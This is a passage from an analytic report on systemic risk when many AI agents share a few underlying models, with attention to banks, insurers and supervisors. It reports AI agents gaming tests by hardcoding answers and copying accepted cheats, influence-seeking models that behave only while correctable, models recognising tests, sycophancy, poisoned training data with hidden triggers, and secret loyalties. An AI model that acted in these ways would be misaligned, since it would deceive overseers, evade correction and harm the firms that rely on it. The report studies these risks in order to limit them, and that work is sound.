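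Finally, the flaw may go unnoticed because each firm sees so few cases. Suppose it causes one strange refund a year at each of 1,000 firms. Each firm's engineers would see one case a year, while someone with access to all the firms' records would find about 19 a week. Even an investigator who suspects the model may be unable to prove that it caused the errors. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, insurers' claims staff can't trace an error to its source without logs and details of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that developers often keep the training data private.

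### Christiano's correlated automation failure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how a failure of this kind could become permanent. Training selects systems that score well. A system that wants influence for its own sake would also score well, because good performance is how it gets more influence. It therefore has a reason to behave while people can still correct it.

Meanwhile, firms and governments hand over more and more work. Eventually they couldn't recover from what Christiano called a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. The influence-seeking systems then have less to gain from cooperating, so they stop. He thought the failure would probably happen during a crisis, such as a war or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail first, and the disruption would push others into conditions unlike those they were trained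 on.

This argument doesn't depend on a concentrated market. Christiano wrote that the concern applies equally to a single computer and to a whole economy of interacting agents. The systems share a training method that rewards influence-seekers, so ten providers that all use it could produce ten influence-seeking models.

He also warned that people who get good at catching small failures may never see a medium-sized one, so a record without large losses is weak evidence of safety. He supported these claims with arguments rather than measurements, and said he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems.

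On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano added that delegation on a large enough scale may be impossible to undo. If people had handed their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they would have no one else to do it, and the AI workers could stop any attempt to go back.

Bengio and colleagues make a more modest claim, which doesn't require any system to seek influence. A few models, mostly from the United States and China, support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one can reach all of these sectors at once. Repairing a model already in use disrupts the firms that depend on it, which gives people a reason to put off the repair even when they know about the fault.

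### Common cause and contagion

In a common-cause failure, agents fail because they share a flaw, even if they have no contact with each other. In *contagion*, one agent's behaviour changes another's. The Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* treats these as separate ways to fail. Cutting the connections between agents can stop contagion, but it does not fix a flaw that every agent already has.

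*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides strong evidence that contagion is possible. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to explain the problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing the expected answer into its code.

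When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams, where each could open a record of its teammates' code. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Catching the cheats did not always prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record still cheated.

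To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built networks of 256 agents and planted a single agent that cheated in every round. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, with no labels. Over the next few rounds, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of agents cheating stayed at 12 percent. The effect didn't last in these networks, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

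A shared model can also make contagion worse. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which ran every agent in the networks, copied accepted cheats almost every time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The readiness to copy therefore depends on the model, and all copies of a model share it. Adding some Claude agents to the networks might have slowed the spread, but Vaid didn't test a mixture. He also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

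*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* shows that contagion has a tipping point. If each failing agent causes fewer than one further failure on average, the outbreak dies out, and above one it can engulf much of the fleet. Below the tipping point, a single failure leads to an average total of

1 ÷ (1 − further failures per failing agent)

so an average of 0.5 further failures gives 2 in total, and 0.9 gives 10. Fewer connections between agents mean fewer further failures.

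An investigator can use the pattern of failures to tell contagion from a common cause. Failures that cluster among agents that share a record or message channel suggest contagion. If agents at unconnected firms all run on the same model and fail in the same way, a common cause is more likely.

### Why the risk doesn't average out

Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 1 percent chance of failing on any given day. On average 100 fail, whether or not the failures are related. But the correlation greatly affects how much the number varies. For *N* agents that each fail with probability *p*, and a correlation ρ between any two of them,

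standard deviation = √(*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ))

| Agents | Average failures | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation at a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 315 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 31 | 3,150 |

When agents fail independently, a larger fleet is more predictable because the standard deviation falls from 10 percent of the average to about 3 percent. With a correlation of 0.1 between failures, the standard deviation stays at more than three times the average regardless of fleet size.

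Ross and colleagues apply the same mathematics to trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each decision that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. Averaging this part across models, however many, could not reduce its variance below about half that of a single model.

A standard deviation of 315 around an average of 100 also means that the failures can't follow a bell curve, since fewer than zero agents can't fail. Most days must be better than average and a few must be much worse. Very different patterns fit the same figures:

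| Pattern | Failures on an ordinary day | Failures on a bad day | Frequency of bad days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and moderate | 0 | 1,090 | 1 in 11 |
| Rare and total | 90 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Both patterns average 100 failures a day, with a correlation of about 0.1. A hidden disposition that needs an unusual trigger would look like the pattern in which bad days are rare, where there is a 69 percent chance that a year passes without one. Anyone who estimated the correlation from that year's records would get a figure close to zero and wrongly conclude that the failures were independent. Testing can't correct this unless it happens to include the trigger.

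For this reason, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* measures risk by the average loss in the worst periods. Suppose ordinary errors cost $10 per agent per month, and in 1 percent of months a shared fault costs another $1,000 per agent. The average loss is $20 per agent. In the worst 5 percent of months, a very large fleet would lose on average

$1,000 × 0.01 ÷ 0.05 + $10 = $210 per agent

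Without the shared fault, the figure would be only $10. Both these inputs and the paper's are invented, because nobody has the loss records to estimate them.

### When four models are safer than one

The value of spreading authority over more models depends on how much authority misaligned models must hold before the harm is serious.

Suppose each model has a 5 percent chance of being misaligned, independently of the others. If every agent runs on one model, the chance that misaligned agents hold all the authority is 5 percent. With four models that have equal authority, this happens only if all four are misaligned, which has a probability of 0.05⁴, or about 0.0006 percent. But the chance that at least one is misaligned rises to 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 percent.

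The table shows the chance that misaligned models hold at least a given share of authority. The last column uses the spending shares from Menlo's 2026 survey, counting each provider as one model and the unlisted 5 percent as a fourth provider.

| Share held by misaligned models | One model | Four equal models | Shares of 55, 31, 9 and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter | 5% | 18.5% | 9.8% |
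| At least half | 5% | 1.4% | 5% |
| At least three-quarters | 5% | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| All | 5% | 0.0006% | 0.0006% |

Splitting authority equally among four models is more dangerous than giving it all to one if a quarter of the authority is enough to do serious harm, and much safer if the harm takes half or more. The split in Menlo's market-share figures gives less protection because the largest provider has more than half of the market by itself, so the chance that misaligned models hold at least half is the same as with a single model.

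Which row matters depends on the harm. A quarter of the authority might be enough to disrupt payments across a country. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption even if no AI system gains control. The kind of takeover Christiano feared would probably need a larger share, because the remaining agents could help people resist it.

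If harm is simply proportional to the share of authority that goes wrong, the number of models makes no difference on average. The expected share is 5 percent in every column. Spreading authority reduces the expected harm only if harm grows faster than the share. For example, if harm grows with the square of the share, and 1 stands for the harm when every agent goes wrong, then

expected harm = *p* × (1 − *p*) × HHI ÷ 10,000 + *p*²

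where *p* is each model's chance of being misaligned. The result is 0.050 for one model, 0.022 for Menlo's shares and 0.014 for four equal models. This gives the HHI a clear meaning for safety, but only for harms that grow in this way.

The calculations also assume that models fail independently, although models from rival providers often fail in the same ways. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that how well several layers of protection work depends on how correlated their failures are, and the same should apply to models.

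Suppose 1 percentage point of each model's 5 percent chance of misalignment comes from a flaw that would affect all four models. The chance that all four are misaligned is then 1 percent, or 1,600 times the earlier figure. Total failure is still five times less likely with four models than with one, but it would be 8,000 times less likely if the models failed independently.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) acknowledges that people also fail together, but suggests that AI agents are naturally less diverse than people, so designers may need to build diversity in. Even that may not prevent joint failures. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* proves that agents on entirely different models can still create a shared risk if they follow one another more closely when conditions get worse, as investors do in a panic.

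The strongest reason to have several models may be that firms can replace one after someone discovers a flaw in it. If every agent runs on one model, firms must choose between misaligned agents and no agents. With four equal models, they could switch off the bad one and move its work to the other three, each of which would need a third more capacity. The table leaves out this advantage because it does not include how long a failure lasts.

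### Closer scrutiny and local limits

One argument for having fewer models is that people can test each one more thoroughly. Suppose the budget covers four rounds of testing, and each round removes half of the remaining risk. Four rounds on a single model reduce its chance of being misaligned from 5 percent to 0.3 percent. One round on each of four models reduces each model's chance only to 2.5 percent. The chance that at least one of the four is misaligned is then 9.6 percent, and the chance that misaligned models hold at least half of the authority is about 0.4 percent. In this example, the single model is safer on both counts.

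This comparison assumes that every round of testing is as useful as the first, but a model that recognises tests might pass all four for the same reason it passed one. If the later rounds find nothing, the single model's chance of being misaligned stays at 2.5 percent, and harms that need half of the authority are about seven times less likely with four models. Concentrating scrutiny on one model therefore makes sense only if the examiners' methods fail in different ways.

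The amount of scrutiny can also change. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that publishing a model's parameters allows many more people to look for flaws.

Another objection is that firms use the same model in different ways. A bank's agent and a hospital's agent have different instructions and tools, and a disposition that appears in one may never appear in the other. Vaid's experiments give this some support. When agents had no teammates' work to copy, 30 of 68 cheated if they had been told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. Firms using this model that happened to leave the sentence out would have had far less cheating.

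But nobody knew in advance that this sentence mattered. A careful firm would have relied on forbidding cheating, and the instructions in both groups did that. Firms also write fewer of their own instructions than it may seem, because a vendor can send the model the same standing instructions for all its customers. A thousand hospitals using the same scheduling product might share one set of instructions.

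Permissions are a more reliable limit than instructions because they restrict what an agent can do, whatever it is inclined to do. If only 2,000 of 10,000 agents can make payments, a flaw can't cause the other 8,000 to make any, as long as the agents can't get around their permissions. Counting all 10,000 agents, instead of only those with the authority to make payments, would overstate the possible losses in this case by a factor of five.

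### The provider as a common cause

If one provider sells all four models in the earlier example, and there is a 1 percent chance that someone subverts the provider, the chance that all four are misaligned is at least 1 percent.

An attacker can subvert a provider by tampering with its training. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. In their hypothetical 2028 scenario, AI agents write about 95 percent of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence operatives break into an AI company, work out which data its filters let through, and plant text of that kind in public code repositories. The company then trains its next coding model on that text.

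The resulting model adds subtle security flaws to software, but only when it detects signs that the software is American. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the code. Researchers take nine months to discover the problem, and every system updated in that time is suspect.

Parts of this fictional scenario are already feasible. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a single security researcher planted text in public repositories that later let users bypass the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1 model. They also cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. Larger training sets therefore may not dilute the poison, and they make it harder to find.

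Concentration can also make an attack more likely. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* examines the case where subverting a model costs the same however many agents run on it, while the attacker's gain grows with every agent. If the attack costs $10 million and access to each firm is worth $100,000 to the attacker, the attack is profitable only when more than 100 firms use the model. So it may be wrong to give a dominant model and a minor one the same 5 percent chance of being misaligned. However, having four providers gives an attacker four companies to try, and breaching the one with the weakest security may be enough.

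An intruder or a government could also force an update. This would be faster than tampering with training, because a provider that runs a closed model can replace it without any action by its customers. The customers' agents would keep their names, permissions and passwords, but a different model would be using them.

The threat may also come from a company's leaders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone, or give it secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Such a model would do what a few people intended, without the knowledge of most of the company's staff or any of its customers. A provider's own safety tests offer little protection if the people in charge of them are part of the plan, so outsiders need to examine this risk.

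Secret loyalties are more speculative than planted triggers. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models they considered could not scheme for an attacker across many situations, but thought future models might soon be able to.

### A fault that everyone could see

In April 2025, one training update to GPT-4o changed the model's behaviour for all its users at about the same time. OpenAI began releasing the update in ChatGPT on a Thursday and finished on the Friday, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas.

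This happened because OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, the new signal weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

OpenAI's checks before the release didn't prevent the flattery. Automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery in its release process and released the model.

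By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

No contagion was involved, because the users' copies of the model didn't need to communicate to behave alike. But a concealed disposition would be much harder to deal with:

| | The GPT-4o update | A concealed disposition |
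|---|---|---|
| When it appears | In ordinary conversations | Only under certain conditions |
| Who can notice it | Any user | Someone who compares cases from many firms |
| Why tests miss it | No test measured flattery | The model may recognise tests, or the tests may lack the trigger |
| Whether an earlier version helps | Yes | Perhaps not, if it has the same disposition |
| What remains after withdrawal | Mostly the effects of bad advice | Payments, altered records and faulty code |

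OpenAI finished rolling back the update about five days after it began releasing it. The nine months in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario are more than fifty times as long. OpenAI could also withdraw the update centrally, which it couldn't have done with other firms' copies of an open-weight model.

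## What regulators, insurers and firms can do with the result

Most of the data needed to measure agents' authority are in firms' permission settings and payment logs. Unlike researchers and survey companies, financial supervisors can require banks to hand these over. Supervisors are therefore in the best position to measure how concentrated that authority is, although so far they have mostly collected data on suppliers and contracts.

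### What supervisors collect

The main international guide is the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities, but its recommendations don't bind them. It proposes indicators in five areas:

| Area | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|
| Outside suppliers | Share of AI applications that come from other companies |
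| Criticality | Registers of the AI services that firms can't operate without |
| Concentration | Number of critical AI services that depend on one provider; providers' market shares in finance |
| Substitutability | Cost of switching to another service, and the time it takes |
| Systemic importance | Share of the sector's assets at firms whose critical operations depend on outside AI |

The Board also suggests counting how many institutions use each of the most popular pre-trained models, because institutions that use the same model may trade in similar ways. That count comes closest to a share by model family, although it gives a large bank and a small one the same weight.

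Practice lags behind these proposals. When the Board surveyed its members in early 2025, fewer than half of the 28 respondents collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often. A yearly survey could easily have missed DeepSeek's rise on Vercel's gateway, which took three months. Definitions also vary. When banks adapt an outside company's model, some report it as a third-party model and others as their own.

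The Board lists misaligned AI as a risk to financial stability but says specific indicators of it are still hard to identify. It tentatively suggests monitoring the share of critical AI systems that aren't calibrated to stay within legal, regulatory and ethical limits. That could reveal careless firms, but a firm can't report that a model is misaligned if it believes the model is sound.

EU supervisors have a better starting point than voluntary surveys, because the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms since January 2025 to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. The authorities used these registers to decide which suppliers to oversee directly, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). *DORA* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists criteria including how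 much damage a supplier's failure could do, how important its customers are and how heavily they rely on it. In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 companies for direct oversight.

The UK has a similar regime for *critical third parties*, suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four, which came under supervision on 13 July 2026. Regulators can make rules for these suppliers and demand information from them. They can also require incident reports, reviews by outside experts and tests of how the suppliers would cope with disruption, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

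### What the registers and designations leave out

Neither the EU's list of November 2025 nor the UK's of July 2026 includes a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft also develop models, but the UK designated them as cloud and technology providers. Both lists can grow, so specialist developers may be added later. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee welcomed the first designations but said the government may need to consider specific AI firms as their use in finance expands.

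Designating a cloud company gives regulators some indirect reach over the AI models it hosts. If a bank runs Claude through Amazon, a UK regulator can ask Amazon how it would keep that service running. But Amazon didn't train Claude and can't explain how training affected it. UK oversight also covers only a supplier's systemic services to the financial sector.

The EU registers have a different gap because they record contracts, and a bank that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines may have no contract for it. The Financial Stability Board warns that pre-trained models often create a dependence on an outside company without a formal contract.

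Even a complete register of contracts wouldn't measure authority. The entry for a model that drafts letters could look just like the entry for one that can release $1 million a day. Supervisors could fill much of this gap by asking each bank, for each model family, how much its agents paid out last month and the most they could pay in a day without a person's approval. These two questions would suit the short questionnaires with a few valuable questions that authorities in the Board's survey recommended.

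Each bank can report its own dependence on a model, but only a supervisor can combine the reports from all banks. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, a study of UK financial regulation, points out that individual firms can't see how far their whole sector depends on one model. Many firms may not see their own dependence either, because the staff who assess a model's fairness and accuracy seldom share a register with those who plan for disruptions.

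### How insurers add up the exposure

Insurers face the same problem. They use the term *accumulation* for the total they would have to pay if one event triggered many policies at once.

Suppose an insurer sells 2,000 policies for agents, each paying up to $5 million, and each policyholder has a 1 percent chance of a full claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer should expect about 20, costing $100 million. But suppose 55 percent of the policyholders use the same provider's model, and a flaw in it leads all of them to claim. The insurer then owes

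2,000 × 0.55 × $5 million = $5.5 billion

which is 55 times the cost of an average year. Selling more policies doesn't help, because the total grows with every customer on that model.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They judged dependence on a few foundation models to be the only threat that creates a new problem for insurance. It fails three of their six tests of whether private insurers can cover a risk: the losses aren't independent, nobody can put a ceiling on the total, and customers wouldn't pay a premium that reflected the worst case. They found no product that covers the combined losses from a provider's failure.

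An insurer can control the total in three ways. One is to set a lower limit for losses that a provider causes. If the policies above paid at most $500,000 for such losses, the worst case would fall from $5.5 billion to $550 million, but each customer would have a tenth as much cover for them.

Another is to charge for the accumulation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives an outline formula that multiplies a customer's expected loss by several factors, including one for accumulation, and divides by 1 minus the profit margin. With an expected loss of $20,000, an accumulation factor of 1.5, a margin of 20 percent and the other factors at 1, the premium is

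$20,000 × 1.5 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = $37,500

compared with $25,000 if the accumulation factor were 1. If insurers charged the extra $12,500 only to customers on the most common model, those customers would pay for some of the risk that their choice adds. This would partly correct the incentive behind monoculture. However, insurers would need to know how many agents run on each model, and the plan says nobody tracks this systematically.

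The simplest way is to exclude the risk. The table gives two exclusions from the study by Leung and colleagues, followed by two policies that do cover AI losses:

| Insurance | What it does |
|---|---|
| Standard US exclusion forms from Verisk | Let insurers remove generative AI from general liability policies, from January 2026 |
| W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Removes AI from several kinds of liability policy; the study counts 39 of the 55 threats as excluded |
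| Armilla's AI liability policy | Covers AI errors and agent failures, up to $25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) policy | Covers agent failures, up to $50 million |

The study relied on public materials, including marketing, so the contracts may cover less than the table suggests. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for AIUC, the coverage limits are also only a tenth or a hundredth of what the largest deployments will need.

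That plan recommends that, for now, policies for agents exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, including outages, hallucinations and systemic defects. This exclusion is reasonable for an insurer that wants to stay solvent. But a firm with such a policy would be covered for its own mistakes in setting up an agent but not for a misaligned model, the loss it would share with thousands of others. Firms should check for this exclusion before treating insurance as protection against concentration.

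The payout also depends on how the policy defines a single loss. Suppose a flaw causes 1,000 wrong refunds of $2,000 each, and the bank has to bear the first $10,000 of every loss. If the refunds count as one loss, the bank can recover $1.99 million. If they count as 1,000 losses, it recovers nothing, because each is below $10,000. Insurers and their customers disputed whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake. A policy for agents should state whether errors caused by the same model flaw count as one loss.

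Leung and colleagues also consider ways to share the risk more widely, such as insurance pools, government guarantees and *catastrophe bonds*, whose investors lose money if a defined event occurs. These bonds need a trigger that everyone can observe, and there is no agreed trigger for AI. An outage or a model's withdrawal would be easy to observe, but a concealed flaw could cause losses for months before either happened.

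### Four measures a firm can take

A firm that finds most of its agents' authority on one model doesn't have to wait for a regulator or an insurer. How well its options work depends on the kind of failure:

| Measure | Outage | Visible fault | Concealed misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider | Helps if it can take over the work | Helps once someone decides to switch | No help until someone discovers it |
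| Automatic switching | Helps most | Helps only if the trigger measures correctness | Little help, and can add exposure |
| Different model to check work | Can make outages worse | Often helps | Can help if the models fail differently |
| Cap on each model's authority | Little direct help | Limits the loss | Limits the loss before anyone notices |

**A second provider** is useful only if it can do the work today. Shelby argues that a documented fallback isn't a real control unless the firm pays for it, staffs it and practises using it. In his example, a firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions, with a call centre as the fallback. The call centre works only while it has enough trained staff to handle the calls, and the firm is constantly tempted to cut them because the assistant works well. A contract with a second model provider can similarly become useless if nobody has tested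 the firm's agents on that provider's model.

**Automatic switching** sends requests to another model when the first one fails. Most monitoring can detect that a model has stopped answering, but a faulty model may keep giving wrong answers that are prompt and well-formed. To catch these, a bank, for example, can mix in refund requests whose correct outcome it knows and switch when the model gets too many of them wrong. These test requests need to look real, since some models recognise tests. Switching also exposes the bank to the second model's flaws, sometimes without anyone having decided to switch.

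**Having a different model check the work** can catch a bad payment even when nobody suspects the model that proposed it. Of the four measures, only this one might reveal a concealed flaw. The checker should make different mistakes from the first model and preferably come from another provider, so that an intruder at one company can't control both. However, payments then require both models to be available. If each is available 99.5 percent of the time and their outages are independent, both are available 99 percent of the time, so the hours when agents can't pay anyone double from about 44 to 87 a year.

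A cap limits what all the agents on one model can do together. It has to cover the whole model family, because five products with limits of $1 million a day each allow $5 million a day in total. The bank's payment system should enforce the cap, so it doesn't depend on the agents' cooperation.

A daily cap slows a loss without limiting the total. At $1 million a day, a flaw that nobody notices for 270 days could still cost $270 million. It is better to cap unchecked payments. Agents on the model could pay out up to $5 million, then no more until staff or ordinary software had compared those payments with the original claims. If that comparison catches the flaw, the loss stays near $5 million. The checks slow payments, so this design makes most sense for large ones.

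A firm worried about outages should start by adding a second provider, while one worried about misalignment should start with caps and checks, because they work even when no one knows which model is at fault.

### Do backups limit correlated losses?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives a more optimistic view of second providers. It argues that most developers of AI applications keep "hot backups", models from other providers that can take over immediately, so a failure at one provider wouldn't take down every application at once.

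The plan cites no data on how common these backups are. Most applications in the OpenRouter records that Borri and colleagues studied used only one model, even though switching is especially easy on a gateway. An idle backup wouldn't appear in those records, so the claim could still be true. Even for outages, a backup can fail when it is needed, as some firms found on 3 September 2026.

A greater weakness is that a backup shortens only part of the time during which a fault does damage:

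loss = loss per day × (days to notice + days to switch)

Suppose a firm needs ten days to move its agents to a new provider, or almost no time if it has a hot backup. The 270 days in the table come from the nine months in Banerjee and Aarne's fictional attack.

| Failure | Time to notice | Total without a backup | Total with a backup | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-hour outage | Minutes | 6 hours | Minutes | Nearly all |
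| Visible fault | 3 days | 13 days | 3 days | 77% |
| Concealed misalignment | 270 days | 280 days | 270 days | 4% |

The insurers' argument is therefore sound for outages and fairly good for obvious faults, but very weak for flaws that nobody has noticed. An insurer that offers a discount for a hot backup should apply it to cover for outages, not to cover for bad decisions by agents.

Halving the time to notice would save 135 days in the last row, far more than the ten saved by the backup. Pooling reports from many firms is probably the best way to do that, since each firm may see only one or two strange cases. The plan proposes a shared database of incidents and near misses, and cites an American programme that collects safety reports from across aviation while protecting the privacy of those who report. US law already lets insurers pool data on claims, so competition between them is the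 main obstacle. The plan also predicts that some disclosure will have to be compulsory, because developers have little reason to volunteer reports of near misses that could hurt their reputations.

### The cost of leaving a provider

All of this assumes that a firm can leave a provider at a reasonable cost, which hardly anyone has measured. The Financial Stability Board recommends that authorities collect estimates of this cost, but it found little evidence that they examine in depth whether firms could replace their AI services.

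Changing models on a gateway can take one line of code, but that is the smallest part of the work for a bank's refund agent. The bank also has to test the new model on past cases, review its permissions, rewrite instructions that suited the old model and get approval from the bank's risk staff. Shelby recommends building software that lets any model fit behind the same interface and avoiding features that only one provider offers. This reduces the engineering work but not the testing.

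Open-weight models make firms less dependent on a provider, because no provider can raise the price of copies that firms already have or cut off access to them. But these models can be harder to remove. Developers can redirect new requests quickly, but every downloaded copy would still have to be found, including those that vendors have adapted, renamed and built into their products. The search would be much shorter for a firm that had already traced which models its products use.

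A firm can estimate how disruptive a switch would be by moving one important agent to the second model for a week, as a drill, and recording the staff hours, the errors and the work that had to wait. A supervisor would want to collect the same result as the firm's "time to switch".

### When one model's share rises from 35 to 60 percent

Suppose a banking supervisor collects the two numbers suggested above and finds that model family A's share of agents' payments has risen from 35 to 60 percent in a year. The merger thresholds don't help here, because they concern pricing power.

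The supervisor should first look at the amounts behind the percentages. If agents paid out $100 million a day at the start, A handled $35 million and the other models $65 million. Two very different changes would produce the same new share:

| | A | Other models | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $35 million | $65 million | 35% |
| Other agents withdrawn | $35 million | $23.3 million | 60% |
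| A expands | $97.5 million | $65 million | 60% |

A flaw in A could misdirect no more money than before in the second row, but nearly three times as much in the third.

Next, the supervisor should confirm that the same banks reported in both years and used the same definitions, then recalculate the share without the largest bank. It should also compare the payments agents made with those they were permitted to make, since A's share of permitted payments could differ from 60 percent.

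Explaining the rise requires data from several sources, because no single company knows enough. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, while customers know how they will use them but may not know the weaknesses.

1. **Banks** can supply each agent's model version, payments, limits and fallback, and the date they last tested that fallback. The supervisor can require this.
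2. **Vendors** know when they changed a product's default model. If the supervisor has no power over them, the banks can ask under their contracts.
3. **Cloud companies** can report which outages would stop A and how much spare capacity they have. Regulators can compel this from designated companies.
4. **A's provider** knows about test results, recent changes and complaints from other industries. Unless it has been designated, the supervisor may have to rely on its cooperation or on the banks' contracts.

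The right response depends on the answers:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The definitions or the reporting banks changed | Correct the earlier figure and do nothing else |
| Banks withdrew agents that ran on other models | Find out why, in case those models had a fault |
| One large bank moved to A | Agree a cap with that bank and watch it test its fallback |
| One vendor made A the default at many banks | Have banks require notice of model changes and a tested alternative |
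| Many banks chose A separately | Set caps across the sector, hold a joint exercise and consider recommending A's provider for designation |
| A's main rivals fail on the same cases | Have people or ordinary software check payments, since switching models won't help much |
| Several banks report the same unexplained error | Cut A's limits at once, preserve the logs and compare the cases |

If many banks chose model A because it works best, capping their agents' authority is a better first step for the supervisor than ordering the banks to diversify. Caps limit the damage from a flaw in any model, and banks can introduce them much faster than they can add a new provider. An order to diversify could also send every bank to the same second model, which helps less if that model shares A's weaknesses.

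The joint exercise should test whether the sector could manage without A. If A's share is 35 percent, the other models would have to handle about 1.5 times their usual number of payments, and if it is 60 percent, 2.5 times. The extra payments would all start on the same day. A bank's fallback might pass that bank's own test and still fail the joint one, because every bank had counted on the same spare capacity.

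If several banks find the same unexplained error, they need to do more than switch models. The supervisor should find out when the suspect version of A went into use and have the banks review payments made since then. Until they finish, A's large payments should require staff approval, and any bank that moves work to another model should start that model with low limits too.
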